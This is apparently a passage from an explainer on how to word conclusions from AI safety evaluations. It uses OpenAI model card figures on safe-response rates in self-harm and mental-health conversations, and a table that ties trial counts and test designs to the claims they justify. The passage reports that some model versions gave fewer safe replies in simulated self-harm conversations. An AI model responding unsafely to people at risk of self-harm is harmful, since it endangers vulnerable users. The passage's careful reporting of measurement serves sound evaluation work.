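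For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two kinds of evidence conflict. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of safe messages fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiment. It plans to investigate. Until OpenAI publishes the size of that experiment, the decline in the simulations seems the stronger evidence on whether difficult conversations have become riskier, and we can learn little about this from the online result.

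### Wording that fits the evidence

The table uses the running example's rates of 3.0% and 5.5%, except in the last row.

| Evidence | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|
| Two published rates without trial counts | "The reported rate was 3.0% in the first run and 5.5% in the second." |
| 400 trials per run, conditions unknown | "The runs don't settle whether the rate changed. Allowing only for sampling noise, the change could be anything from −0.3 to +5.3 points." |
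| 4,000 trials per run, conditions unknown | "The measured rate rose by more than sampling noise can easily explain. The update, changed conditions or both could be responsible." |
| 4,000 trials per run, and repeat runs over several weeks that rarely differ by more than 0.5 points | "The update probably raised the rate. Changed conditions would have to account for at least 1.6 points to make the rest of the rise non-significant." |
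| 4,000 trials per model, tested side by side | "There is strong evidence that the update raised the rate on prompts like these." |
| A side-by-side test whose whole interval lies below an agreed margin of 2 points | "If the update raised the rate on prompts like these, it was probably by less than 2 points." |

The table omits "The model is as safe as before" because no finite test can justify that conclusion. An evaluator can write "We found no significant difference" if they also report the smallest change that the test could reliably have detected.

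We can fairly conclude that the October version of GPT-5 Instant gives far fewer unsafe replies than the August version in the difficult mental-health conversations that OpenAI selected. For self-harm intent, one card shows a gain of 5.9 points and the next shows none, so it is unclear from the published scores whether the update helped.
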